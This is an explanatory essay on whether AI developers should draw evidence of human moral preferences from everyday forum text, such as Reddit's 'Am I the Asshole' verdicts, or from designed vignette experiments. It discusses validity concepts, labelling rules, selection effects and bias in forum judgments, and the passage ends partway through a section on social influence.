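# Everyday moral text or purpose-built experiments: where AI systems should get their evidence of human moral preferences

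## Two ways to find out what people think is right

A moral preference is a person's ranking of the available actions in a situation as morally better or worse. Researchers cannot observe this ranking directly, so they infer it from people's judgments or choices. Developers now need such evidence to build AI systems that respect human moral preferences. Some of it is naturally occurring moral text, meaning descriptions and judgments that people wrote for their own purposes, such as forum posts about family quarrels. The rest comes from elicitation, in which researchers present people with designed questions or choices and record the answers. Psychologists have disputed since at least the 1930s whether controlled studies or ordinary life are the better guide to how people think, and much of the vocabulary for comparing the two sources comes from that dispute.

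On Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they did wrong. A woman might write that her brother, who is behind on his rent and never repaid his last loan, asked her for another and she refused. Hundreds of people might reply, most of them taking her side. A researcher could later download her post together with the majority verdict.

Another researcher can study the same dilemma without the woman. He writes a vignette, a short invented scenario, in which someone refuses to lend money to a relative. He leaves three blanks: the amount (200, 2,000 or 20,000 dollars), the relative (a brother, a half-brother or a cousin) and the need (a holiday, the rent or an operation). That makes 27 versions. A computer fills the blanks at random for each respondent, who then rates how wrong the refusal was.

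### From a case to a label

Both approaches follow the same steps. Someone chooses the cases, someone chooses the respondents, the respondents answer a question, and the researcher combines their answers into a label, which is the single answer or distribution of answers that a dataset attaches to a case. A developer then trains or scores a model on the labels. Developers who treat the labels as correct call them ground truth, though people disagree about whether any set of answers deserves that name in ethics.

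On the forum, the people with the quarrels choose the cases. The loan is in the dataset because it troubled the woman enough to write about it, and the dataset has only her version. Her brother may remember the last loan as a gift. In the survey, the researcher chooses the cases, and a cousin who wants 20,000 dollars for a holiday appears as often as a brother who is short of rent, however rare such requests are in life.

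Forum respondents are whoever happened to read the post and felt like judging it. A survey researcher can draw a sample that matches a national population in age, sex and region, though not all do. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare, the respondents were whoever visited the website. Forum commenters answer the same question about every post (who is at fault?), and they can read each other's replies or ask the poster for details before they answer. Survey respondents answer a question the researcher wrote, and they do so alone, knowing only what the vignette contains.

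Now suppose that 70 percent of respondents find the refusal acceptable and 30 percent find it wrong. With either forum posts or the survey, a researcher can use a majority label, which drops the disagreement, or a distribution, which keeps it. But because the survey varied the three features independently, the researcher can also estimate how much each one shifts the rating, then predict a label for a combination that few respondents saw. A model trained on forum posts learns from long, untidy accounts in which the writer's tone might predict the verdict as well as the facts do. With vignettes, a tester can change only the amount and see whether the model's rating moves as the human ratings did.

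If forum labels and survey labels disagree about the loan, the cause could be at any of these steps. Memory researchers have met the same problem. Studies in natural settings often found that people did better at recalling things freely than at recognising them, while laboratory studies usually found the reverse. In *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, Kvavilashvili and Ellis describe how the psychologists Koriat and Goldsmith resolved the conflict. The laboratory studies had counted how many items people got right in total, while the studies in natural settings had counted what share of the reported items was right. The laboratory recognition tests had also forced people to answer, while the laboratory recall tests let them stay silent. When Koriat and Goldsmith varied these two factors separately, they got the "natural" pattern inside a laboratory,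 which showed that the conflict came from how memory was measured rather than from the setting.

### Four things a label may record

A label on the loan case could record a judgment of someone else's act ("she was wrong to refuse"), a prediction of one's own act ("I would refuse"), or the choice a person actually makes when her brother calls. It could also record her considered view of what ought to be done, after she has learned the facts, heard the objections and thought it over. The same person can give four different answers. She may think refusal permissible, predict that she would give in, refuse when the time comes, and decide a month later that she should have offered half.

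Experiments have found some of these gaps. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* (Carron, Blanc and Brigaud, 2022) reviews studies in which people either read about a harmful act or carried it out, and suggests that different psychological mechanisms probably produce the two responses. In one study it describes, 66 percent of participants predicted they would give a painful shock to one mouse to spare five, and 84 percent did so when they believed the decision was real.

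Forum verdicts are nearly always judgments of someone else's act. Surveys can ask for a judgment or a prediction and, with more effort, can stage a small real choice. A considered view is harder to get from either source, because a commenter scrolling past and a respondent on the twentieth vignette both answer quickly. People also may not always have a settled preference to record. *Moral preference reversals* (2024), a paper on sacrificial dilemmas (scenarios in which harming one person prevents harm to several), favours the view that people at least sometimes construct a moral judgment on the spot, depending on the context and the task. If so, the label depends partly on how the question is asked.

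### Internal and external validity

Internal validity is how far a study's design lets a researcher attribute a difference in answers to the feature that varied. The loan survey has high internal validity because random assignment balances everything except the loan amount on average. If respondents condemn refusing to lend 200 dollars more than refusing to lend 20,000, the amount caused the difference. Forum posts about large loans differ from posts about small ones in other ways too, such as the age of the writers and the state of the family.

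A carelessly designed study can lose this advantage. In the best-known sacrificial dilemma, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one version, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person; in another, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Bauman, McGraw and Warren (2012), in *Revisiting External Validity*, object that such versions usually differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference changed people's answers.

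External validity is how far a result holds for other people, situations and measures. It depends partly on internal validity, since a study that can't separate two possible causes gives little to generalise from. But Kvavilashvili and Ellis point out that a tightly controlled study can still fail to generalise.

### Ecological validity, then and now

People who prefer everyday material usually say that it has more "ecological validity". The term has two meanings, and the older one is quite precise. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception who worked in Vienna and then at Berkeley, used it for the correlation between a cue and the state of the world that the cue indicates. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, illustrate it with an observer who guesses a stranger's age. Three correlations are in play:

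- between hair colour and actual age, which is the ecological validity of hair colour as a cue;
- between hair colour and the observer's guess, which Brunswik called cue utilisation;
- between the guess and the actual age, which he called achievement.

The ecological validity of a cue is thus a fact about the environment and does not depend on anyone running a study. In the loan case, the brother's record of unpaid debts is a cue to whether he will repay this loan. Its ecological validity is the correlation between past and future repayment across actual loans.

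Brunswik used a different term, ecological generality, for whether results carry over to life, and had a method for it, representative design. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), he complained of a double standard: psychologists carefully sampled people from the population they wanted to describe, but used whatever situations were handy. In one study of whether people can judge intelligence from faces, 274 judges looked at photographs of only 12 children. In another case, a large crowd failed to tell a railroad president from a criminal when both sat on a stage. A psychologist cited this as proof that nobody can judge character from appearance, although the crowd had seen only two faces.

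Brunswik's remedy was to sample situations as well as people. In his demonstration, an assistant stopped a university student at random moments in her daily routine and had her estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, then measured the object. From 174 such situations, Brunswik analysed the 93 in which she saw the object square on and found a correlation of about .99 between her estimates and the true sizes. With one main subject, the study provided little evidence about people in general but a good deal about the situations that student met. Brunswik thought generalising across situations might be more important than generalising across people, since individuals are probably more alike than situations are. He also admitted that the work took an "almost inordinate amount" of time and left open how practical the method would be.

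A moral dataset needs to sample both people and situations. If ten thousand respondents judge the same 27 loan vignettes, their answers give a reliable estimate of what people think about those vignettes, but a weak one of what they think about family obligations.

The looser meaning, now the usual one, is roughly what Brunswik meant by ecological generality. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines ecological validity as the degree to which a research context is indicative of, or can be generalised to, real-world environments. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits the change to Martin Orne, a psychiatrist and psychologist who studied hypnosis. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, partly supports this. He uses the term for "appropriate generalization from the laboratory to nonexperimental situations",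 but his footnote presents this as Brunswik's own usage, so he seems to have changed the meaning unintentionally. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, dated the change to only about 25 years earlier and could not name who began it, but Orne's paper is a decade older than that. It is still unclear whether anyone preceded Orne.

Hammond regarded the new usage as a corruption. Kihlstrom defends both senses, arguing that the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment. That seems right, if incomplete. If a vignette's details don't indicate what they would in real life, people's judgments of it are a poor guide to their judgments in real life.

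Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) make a more serious complaint in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*. They argue that the phrase "real world" is too vague to support any claim about generalising unless the researcher names the situations in question. They cite a dispute from the 1890s, when Edward Thorndike timed hungry cats escaping from boxes and Wesley Mills objected that cats in boxes do not behave naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had not said what made the boxes unsuitable: "He simply names them unnatural." Holleman and colleagues want researchers to write about attention while baking a cake or sitting in a waiting room, rather than "real-world attention".

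The objection applies directly to moral text. Forum posts are about as natural as evidence gets, but that doesn't make them representative of the cases that matter for a given AI system. These target cases are the situations in which the system will have to act or advise, in the proportions in which it will meet them. The loan quarrel is close to the target cases of a system that helps people word difficult messages to relatives, but not to those of a system that allocates hospital beds.

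### Three kinds of realism

"Realistic" needs the same unpacking, and the criticism of trolley problems by Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, supplies it. They distinguish three properties:

- Mundane realism is how closely the events in a study resemble what participants meet in everyday life.
- Experimental realism is how far the study engages participants and gets them to take it seriously.
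- Psychological realism is whether the same mental processes operate in the study as in its counterpart outside.

Bauman and colleagues think trolley problems do poorly on all three. Their participants rated the trolley scenarios as much less realistic than short scenarios about abortion or gay marriage. In their survey of undergraduates, 63 percent reported laughing at least a little at the footbridge version, and 33 percent at the switch version. The evidence on psychological realism is more indirect. People who hold a moral conviction strongly tend to feel uncomfortable around those who disagree. With trolley problems, Bauman and colleagues found that link only among the minority who considered the scenario fairly realistic.

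They do not want to abandon such dilemmas. A study of whether something can happen, rather than how often it does, may not need everyday events, though they think it always needs psychological realism. An everyday or topical setting does not necessarily change the answers. Carron and colleagues gave French participants a dilemma about scarce medical care during the Covid-19 pandemic, with and without the pandemic setting, and the setting made no difference to the responses. In their second experiment, the responses did depend on whether the proposed sacrifice could plausibly work.

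The loan vignette has high mundane realism. Its experimental realism is doubtful by the twentieth version, and its psychological realism is unknown because the respondent does not have to deal with the brother afterwards. The forum does slightly better on some of these measures. The quarrel is real to the woman who wrote the post, but the strangers whose verdicts become the label are judging a short text about people they will never meet, just as vignette respondents are.

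### Control and its price

Designed studies are also prone to demand characteristics, Orne's term for cues that let participants guess what a study is about and what answer the researcher expects. A respondent who notices that only the amount changes between vignettes can guess that the amount is supposed to matter, and may answer accordingly.

The memory researcher Alan Baddeley, whom Kvavilashvili and Ellis quote, described a tension behind most of these distinctions: researchers need to control what they study, but they also need to preserve what made it worth studying. Outside the survey, a request for 20,000 dollars tends to come with a serious need, and often with a long family history. Random assignment separates these features (Brunswik called such variables artificially "untied"), which lets a researcher measure the effect of each one but also produces combinations that hardly anyone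 encounters. In the forum's posts, the features stay together as the writers encountered them, so it is hard to tell which ones the judges were responding to.

Neither choice determines whether a result will generalise. Some naturalistic memory studies asked people to remember to post a card or make a phone call on a set date, but the researchers could not control who used reminders or who remembered and did not bother. One of the most reliable findings about memory, the advantage of spaced practice, came from experiments with nonsense syllables. In 1897 Adolf Jost reported that people recalled a list about three times as well when they spread 24 repetitions over twelve days instead of three. Later studies were needed to show that the result applied outside the laboratory, and they found the same advantage in school spelling lists, in statistics lectures and among post office workers learning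 to type postcodes.

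## Moral judgments collected from online forums

"Am I the Asshole?", the forum in the loan example, began in 2013 with a dispute over an office thermostat. Marc Beaulac, a photographer who had to wear a suit at work, left the air conditioning on when a colleague dressed for the beach complained of the cold, and told her to put on a sweater. He wanted strangers to tell him whether he had been wrong. Reddit consists of discussion boards that its users create and run. Its general question board rejected his question several times (Reagle, 2025, *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*), so he started his own board. He later told the public radio station WHYY that one person replied and took his side (*What's fueling the rise of AITA*). By 2026 the forum had 2.8 million visitors a week (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*).

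### How a post gets its verdict

The title of a post begins with "AITA", or with "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole") if the writer has not acted yet. The writer then describes the conflict, and commenters judge it with one of five codes:

- YTA ("you're the asshole"): the writer is at fault.
- NTA ("not the asshole"): the writer is not at fault, and the other party is.
- ESH ("everyone sucks here"): both sides are at fault.
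- NAH ("no assholes here"): nobody is at fault.
- INFO: the commenter needs more information.

Readers can also vote each comment up or down. After 18 hours, a bot labels the post with the verdict of the highest-scoring comment (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*, 2022). The bot could therefore label the loan post YTA even if most commenters wrote NTA, as long as a YTA comment had the highest score. Whoever writes the top comment earns a point towards a series of joke titles.

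The forum's rules limit what researchers can find there. Moderators remove posts that ask for advice instead of judgment. They also prohibit posts about violence, revenge, reproductive autonomy and conflicts with large demographic groups. Nguyen and colleagues accept that some of these conflicts are moral, but their data exclude them.

### What researchers get from it

One attraction of online forums is their scale. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, analysed 369,161 posts and about 11 million comments. Even a kind of conflict that appears in only one post in a hundred would still supply about 3,700 cases.

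The posts also carry context that vignettes usually lack. More than 80 percent of those in the Yudkin study mention an identifiable relationship, such as "my sister" or "my manager", whereas moral psychologists have often left the relationship between the people in their scenarios unspecified. Nguyen and colleagues add that the writer also frames the problem, which in a survey somebody else has already done, and that no experimenter is present whom anyone might want to please. (The writers do have an audience, of course, and may want to please that.)

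Above all, the codes let a computer collect the verdicts. For *Scruples*, an early machine-learning dataset, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) used search rules that look for the five abbreviations and their variants. They checked the rules by hand on 625 comments and got an average F1 score of 92 percent. F1 combines the share of extracted verdicts that were right with the share of real verdicts that the rules caught. The rules did worst on INFO, where they missed about a fifth of the cases. With ordinary conversation, a researcher would first have to decide whether each comment condemned anyone.

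Reddit data has become harder to get. Most of this research relied on Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit's posts and comments. Reagle reports that the archive closed after Reddit restricted access in 2023 and later reopened only for moderators. More recent collections tend to be smaller. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used Reddit's own interface for *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* and ended up with 2,939 posts from early 2025.

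### What people ask about

Nguyen and colleagues studied what the quarrels are about. They gathered 108,307 posts from before May 2020 and applied a statistical method to most of them, which produced 70 clusters based on words that tend to occur together. Three members of the team independently proposed a name for each cluster, and after merging duplicates they had 47 topics that covered about 94 percent of the posts. The topics include family, communication, relationships, manners and money. None covers medical dilemmas, probably because few people face one in daily life.

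The team then asked 285 online participants which topics fitted particular posts. On posts new to the method, participants chose its first-ranked topic 59 percent of the time and at least one of its top two 82 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe each post by a pair of topics. The loan quarrel would probably come under family and money. Some pairs, such as restaurants and music, occur more often than chance would predict, although neither topic is an obvious source of moral trouble.

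Nguyen and colleagues also searched for moral words with a dictionary that sorts them into five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). They found at least one such word in about 95 percent of posts, but none in 43 percent of the top-scoring comments. In one of those comments, a user condemned the writer of a post for firing a recently bereaved employee without first giving him a chance to improve. Nguyen and colleagues read that as an appeal to fairness and authority, yet the comment contains no word from the dictionary. A program can therefore collect verdicts from the forum quite reliably, but this method often misses the reasons for them.

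Yudkin and colleagues classified the posts by the kind of wrong the writer was worried about. Three of them read about 400 posts and drafted a list of types, which they tested on another 100. The final list has 29 types. The team then recruited 1,227 people online to label 5,090 posts. Nearly every post had three or four readers, who picked all the types that applied and rated how well each one fitted.

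To classify the other 364,071 posts, the team trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to predict the human ratings from the text. They tested it ten times, each time training on nine tenths of the labelled posts and predicting the ratings for the remaining tenth. The test used six broad themes into which they had grouped the types. The model's predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.51 on average. When the team held out one human rater per post and compared that person with the rest, the correlation was 0.58. The model therefore did nearly as well as a single rater, who is not a very dependable guide to how others will classify a post.

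Another of their reliability figures is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. At least two raters agreed on at least one type for 88 percent of the labelled posts, but each rater picked nearly three types per post on average. Three raters who each picked three of the 29 types at random would agree this much on about two thirds of posts.

The frequencies are thus a model's estimates, and they add up to more than 100 percent because a post can belong to several types. The most common type, found in 44.2 percent of posts, was relational transgression, which means doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of. Overreacting to someone's behaviour appeared in 35.7 percent, and relational omission, which means not doing what the other person wants or expects, in 24.0 percent. Unintended harm appeared in 22.9 percent and rudeness in 21.2 percent. Thirteen of the 29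 types appeared in more than a tenth of the posts. Moral psychologists have paid little attention to some fairly common types, such as telling a hurtful truth (14.3 percent) or having a feeling that one suspects is wrong (12.7 percent).

### What commenters condemn

Yudkin and colleagues measured condemnation as the share of verdicts on a post that were YTA or ESH, giving more weight to comments with more upvotes. They used only posts in which the writer had done the thing being judged. On these posts, condemnation averaged 31 percent.

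Cheating, meaning the betrayal of a cooperative or trusting arrangement, drew the most condemnation, at 45.3 percent. Deliberate dishonesty followed at 43.2 percent, passing judgment on others at 42.7 percent, and intentional harm at 39.2 percent. Relational omission was lowest, at 23.6 percent, and the woman who refused her brother a loan would fall into this group. Yudkin and colleagues suggest that people who turn down such requests may worry more than they need to. People may also post mostly the refusals they can defend.

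These figures do not show that people think cheating is worse than hurting someone on purpose. Yudkin and colleagues point out that they could not hold severity constant, and that the worst harms probably never reach the forum because nobody needs to ask about them. The harm in a typical post might be an insult. The gap is also small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. A survey could test this more directly by pairing lies and injuries that people rate as equally serious.

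Forum verdicts mostly matched the patterns that experiments had already established. Commenters condemned intentional harm more than unintended harm (39.2 versus 34.7 percent) and lying more than concealing (43.2 versus 35.1 percent). They also condemned relational transgressions more than omissions (32.7 versus 23.6 percent), which fits the finding that people judge actions more harshly than failures to act. This is decent evidence that forum verdicts depend on some of the same features as answers in the laboratory.

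### A check against a national sample

Reddit's users are younger than Americans overall, and those who post and comment on the forum may be unrepresentative in other ways. For a second, preregistered study, Yudkin and colleagues therefore recruited people in proportions that matched the US census. They asked each person to describe an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong. After removing answers that were too short or written by ChatGPT, they had 510 left. Another 144 people sorted these stories into the 29 types and rated how wrong each writer had been.

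The types that were common on Reddit were mostly common in the national sample too, with a correlation of 0.73; the team had predicted at least 0.4. However, the most common type was unintended harm in the national sample and relational transgression on Reddit. In an exploratory analysis, the types that Reddit users condemned more also received higher wrongness ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This gives some support to treating "asshole" verdicts as moral judgments rather than opinions about someone's character.

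Both correlations are across the 29 types. Each type contributes one pair of numbers, such as the average condemnation of broken promises on Reddit and their average wrongness in the national sample. The two groups of judges read different stories, so the correlations don't measure whether they would agree about any particular story.

Suppose a forum and a panel judge the same ten lies and ten broken promises, and each condemns six of the lies and three of the promises. Their rates for the two types match exactly, but they would still disagree on 14 of the 20 cases if they condemned only two of the same lies and none of the same promises. Correlation also ignores a constant difference in harshness, so it would still be perfect if the panel condemned every type 20 percentage points more often than the forum did.

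The 0.68 has another limit. Yudkin and colleagues describe the people who told the stories as representative of the United States, but do not say the same of the 144 people who judged them. The result is therefore good evidence that ordinary Americans have similar kinds of moral worries to Reddit users, but weaker evidence that they would reach similar verdicts.

The first study contains a more direct comparison. The people who labelled the 5,090 posts also gave their own verdicts, and the share of them who condemned the writer of each post correlated at 0.59 with the share on Reddit. Each post had only three or four raters, so chance would lower the correlation. But the team chose equal numbers of condemned, excused and disputed posts, which spreads the verdicts out more than on the forum as a whole and probably raises it. The two groups tended to lean in the same direction but often disagreed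 about individual posts.

### Keeping the disagreement

Noise in individual verdicts may do little harm to an average over thousands of posts. Disagreement among commenters matters more when a model learns from posts one at a time, because each post needs a label. *Scruples*, an early attempt to deal with this disagreement, contains 32,766 stories posted between November 2018 and April 2019, with 626,714 judgments. Lourie and colleagues counted only comments that replied directly to the post, which are more likely to be independent of one another, and gave each comment the same weight regardless of its votes. Because writers sometimes edit their posts in response to comments, the team recovered the original text from a copy that a bot had saved.

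Lourie and colleagues kept the counts for all five verdicts. In the part of the data for which they report the split, 54.4 percent of individual judgments blamed the other party, 29.8 percent the writer, 8.9 percent nobody and 4.8 percent everybody, and the rest asked for more information. Models had to predict how the verdicts on each story would divide. The researchers argued that disagreement about a moral question is a fact about the community that a model should learn, and should not be treated as error in the data.

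Some of the spread is still sampling error, because the median story has only eight judgments. If 60 percent of the community would excuse a writer and eight members comment independently, a majority of the eight will condemn her about 17 percent of the time, and they will split evenly about 23 percent of the time. To see how much this limits prediction, Lourie and colleagues estimated the score of a predictor given the true probability of each verdict for every story, but not told who happened to comment. It would score about 0.71 on an F1 measure averaged over the five verdicts, where 1 is perfect. Human performance was 0.49.

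They also replaced the single probability per verdict that an ordinary classifier gives with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible division of opinion. An ordinary classifier's output of 50 percent is ambiguous because the community may be evenly divided, or it may be unanimous in a direction the model cannot determine. The Dirichlet distribution has one positive number, α, for each verdict, and the expected share of a verdict is its α divided by the sum of them all. With two verdicts, the settings (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give an expected share of 50 percent. Under (1, 1), every division from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, so the prediction is almost uninformative. Under (50, 50), about 95 percent of the probability lies on divisions between 40 and 60 percent, which is a confident prediction that people will disagree.

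In most of the comparisons, models trained on all the judgments predicted the division of opinion modestly better than models trained only on the majority verdict. The exception was a method that treated every comment as a separate example, which let a few stories with thousands of comments dominate.

The second part of *Scruples* removes all the context. Lourie and colleagues paired 10,000 short descriptions of actions from the post titles and paid crowd workers to choose the less ethical one. In one pair, all five workers thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The language models of 2020 came close to human performance on the pairs (0.78 against 0.80) but fell well short on the full stories. Lourie and colleagues suspect that the models had more trouble following a long account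 than making a basic moral judgment. If so, the context that makes forum posts attractive as evidence also made them harder to learn from, at least for those models.

### One post, several labels

Research teams differ in how they turn these counts into a label. Suppose the loan post has 100 verdicts: 60 NTA, 25 YTA, 10 ESH and 5 NAH. Suppose also, for now, that every comment has the same number of votes.

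The simplest rule is to label each post with its majority verdict. In one overview of their data, Yudkin and colleagues call a post NTA if less than a third of its verdicts are negative, YTA if more than two thirds are, and controversial in between. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) keep only the NTA and YTA comments and record the level of consensus, from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity.

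| Rule | Calculation | Label for the loan post |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | 60 of 100 are NTA | Not at fault |
| One-third and two-thirds cut-offs | (25 + 10) / 100 = 35% negative | Controversial |
| NTA and YTA only | 60 / (60 + 25) = 71% | 71% consensus that the refusal was acceptable |

The two rows have different labels, although people's opinions of the loan did not change. A developer who used the first label would train a model to excuse the woman. With the second, the developer might exclude the post as too disputed to have a right answer, or use it to test whether a model recognises a hard case.

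The cut-offs are sensitive to small changes. If two of the YTA commenters had written NTA, the negative share would be 33 percent, just under a third, and the post would count as NTA. The third rule does not reflect a difference that seems important. Another post with 60 NTA, 25 YTA, no ESH and 15 NAH would also have 71 percent consensus, but only a quarter of its commenters would blame the writer, compared with 35 percent on the loan post. The rule excludes the ten people who thought that both the woman and her brother had behaved badly.

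Votes can change the result further. Suppose that one YTA comment on the loan post has 700 upvotes and the other 99 comments have five each. Yudkin and colleagues weight verdicts by votes, so the negative share would be 73 percent and the post would count as YTA. The forum's bot would also label it YTA. So would *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which uses the top comment as a proxy for ground truth. Such reversals are probably uncommon, since Yudkin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between weighted and unweighted shares across their posts. They justify the weighting by arguing that most users express their opinion by voting without commenting.

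Many teams reduce the codes to two groups, with YTA and ESH on one side and NTA and NAH on the other. Chen and colleagues do so, as does *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026), which also discards INFO. Using two groups can make agreement easier. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort 100 pieces of free-form advice from language models into the five categories, the two agreed on 66 percent, compared with 89 percent on the simpler question of whether the advice blamed the writer. However, the two-group label no longer shows whether the brother did anything wrong.

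In the Australian National University article *Algorithm charts moral culture in 100k dilemmas*, Nguyen objects to an earlier step, in which researchers take a verdict with, say, 70 percent support and have their models treat it as correct. "Moral problems just don't have one answer," he says. Even if some do, the ground truth for the loan post depends partly on which rule the researcher chose. If a dataset contains only the final label, later users can't tell whether another rule would have reversed it.

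## Selection and social influence in forum judgments

The forum's users shape the evidence before a researcher chooses a labelling rule. The woman who wrote about her brother's loan knew that strangers would read her post and judge her, even though no researcher was watching. That audience could affect whether she posted and how she told the story. The commenters also have an audience, and most can see what others have said.

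### Which quarrels people post

People post when they are unsure whether they did wrong. Yudkin and colleagues define an everyday moral dilemma as a situation in which the morally right action is uncertain. Someone who stole from a friend and knows it was wrong has little reason to post, and neither does someone who returned a lost wallet. The forum therefore contains few easy judgments, even though those are the ones a model should get wrong least often.

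Moderators narrow the range further. They exclude subjects such as violence and reproductive autonomy, and they delete posts that are untruthful or not about a conflict between people (Xi and Singh, 2023, *The blame game*). They would probably delete a post about feeling guilty for eating meat unless it involved a quarrel with someone else.

Researchers then apply their own filters, often keeping only posts with many comments so that the verdicts are reliable. Of Chen and colleagues' 102,998 initial posts, only 9,998 had at least 50 usable verdicts. Xi and Singh also required 50, and they dropped every post whose official verdict differed from the majority of comments. The popular posts that remain may not resemble the rest. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021), which covers 7,500 posts and 1.26 million verdicts, reports that posts judged NTA typically get higher scores than posts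 whose writers are judged at fault.

Even a forum without rules or filters would contain only the moral concerns that people put into words, and they may do that less often than they think. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) asked 581 people how much of their daily conversation touched on morality. Their estimates averaged 21.5 percent across four ways of asking. The team also used recordings from 542 people in the United States, made by a phone app that switched on briefly throughout the day. Trained assistants read all 50,961 transcripts and found moral content in 4.7 percent, even with a category for general words such as "right" and "wrong". A computer analysis of 111,886 Facebook posts found it in 2.2 percent.

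The difference between 21.5 and 4.7 percent probably overstates people's error. Participants estimated the share of conversations that touched on morality, while the assistants coded short snippets. An hour-long conversation with one moral remark would count as moral in the first measure, but most snippets from it would count as non-moral in the second. The recordings also came from whatever groups the team had access to, including breast cancer patients and recently separated adults. Atari and colleagues acknowledge that people also think about things they do not discuss. In an earlier study that they describe, Hofmann and colleagues repeatedly asked people during the day whether they had done, witnessed or heard about something moral or immoral, and people said yes in 28.9 percent of episodes. Repeated questions may have made people look for such events, but much of moral life could still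 go undiscussed. A forum where every post asks a moral question is a small and unusual part of moral life.

### Who writes and who judges

People aged 18 to 29 make up 44 percent of Reddit's users, according to figures that Yudkin and colleagues cite. The forum's writers seem to be younger still. Many state their age and gender with a code such as "25F", and Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024) collected 33,421 such posts for *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*. Women wrote 65 percent of the posts, and nearly half of the writers were between 19 and 26. In Xi and Singh's data, 59 percent of the writers in the four age groups they compared were 25 or younger, and only 2 percent were between 46 and 55. A post about a quarrel between a young woman and her mother-in-law will therefore usually give the younger woman's account.

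Commenters have less reason to state their age, so little is known about the people whose verdicts become the labels. Information about country is also limited. The posts are in English, and Yudkin and colleagues limit their conclusions to the United States, where they checked their results against a national sample. Commenters might judge the loan quite differently in a country where relatives routinely pool their money.

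### One side of the story

Xi and Singh studied how a writer's wording relates to the verdict in 32,696 posts from July 2020 to July 2021, all judged either YTA or NTA. Their software separated words about the writer from words about everyone else, and recorded who acted and who was acted upon. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate how each feature changed the odds that the writer would be blamed.

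The odds are the chance of blame divided by the chance of no blame, so a 30 percent chance means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. An odds ratio of 2 doubles those odds to 0.86, which is a 46 percent chance. The last column of the table applies each ratio to a post that starts with a 30 percent chance of blame.

| Feature of the post | Odds ratio for blaming the writer | A 30% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
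| Writer appears as the one who acts | 1.93 | 45% |
| Writer appears as the one acted upon | 0.53 | 19% |
| Sad words about the writer | 0.31 | 12% |
| Words of disgust about the others | 2.16 | 48% |
| Hedging words | 0.66 | 22% |
| Negative tone overall | 3.18 | 58% |

Each ratio is for a one-unit increase, and the units differ, so the table does not show which feature matters most. The directions of the ratios do show that writers who present themselves as sad or as victims tend to escape blame, and that those who express disgust at the other party tend to be blamed. Xi and Singh connect the first pattern with a psychological theory that people see a wrong as one person harming another, so whoever looks like the victim seems less guilty.

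But these correlations do not separate the effect of the narrator's description from the effect of the events themselves. A woman who slapped her brother will appear as the one who acts, even if she describes it honestly. The features also predict verdicts only modestly, with an F1 score of 0.65 when combined with the post's topic and vocabulary, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. A researcher could isolate the narrator's influence by collecting both siblings' accounts of the same loan and randomly assigning each reader one of them.

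Commenters also blame men more often than women. Xi and Singh put the difference at 53 percent and found it whether the man was the writer or the other party. They class this association as small, and also report small associations with age for writers up to 45. The association with age was about as strong for writers aged 46 to 55 but not statistically significant, probably because that group had only 136 posts. In Betti and colleagues' data, the odds of blame were 2.21 times as high for male writers as for female writers. Since 22 percent of all writers were blamed, this works out to about 31 percent of the men and 17 percent of the women.

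Commenters may be harsher on men, or men may post about worse behaviour. To separate these explanations, Betti and colleagues paired posts by men with posts by women that described similar situations. Paired posts had to be close in meaning, as measured by a language model, and share a broad topic, and their writers could be no more than five years apart in age. A second model estimated from the text how likely it was that a man had written each post, and paired posts had to have similar estimates. The team randomly swapped gendered words while training this model to keep it from simply relying on phrases like "my wife".

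Betti and colleagues found 699 pairs using the loosest matching rule they examined closely. In these pairs, commenters blamed the man 6 percentage points more often than the woman (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 10), compared with about 14 points before matching. People familiar with the forum read 100 of the pairs and rated 63 percent of them as similar. The gap was 3 points in the similar pairs and 30 points in the others. Betti and colleagues conclude that commenters are not biased by gender, except perhaps when judging posts about friendship and relationships.

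That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The interval for the similar pairs runs from −10 to 16 points, which includes both zero and the whole original gap. The result from the 699 pairs is more precise, and it suggests that much of the gap arises because men and women post different stories. However, those pairs cover only 6 percent of the men's posts, because most had no close enough match.

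### Judging after seeing other verdicts

Commenters on a live post can read earlier verdicts and see how many votes they have. Chen and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment on whether this kind of information changes people's judgments. They chose 135 posts across 32 topics, with 54,827 verdicts, and sorted the verdicts by whether they blamed the post's writer. For each post, they calculated the share of verdicts on each side. They also used a language model to classify whether each commenter sounded certain, and calculated the share of commenters on each side who did.

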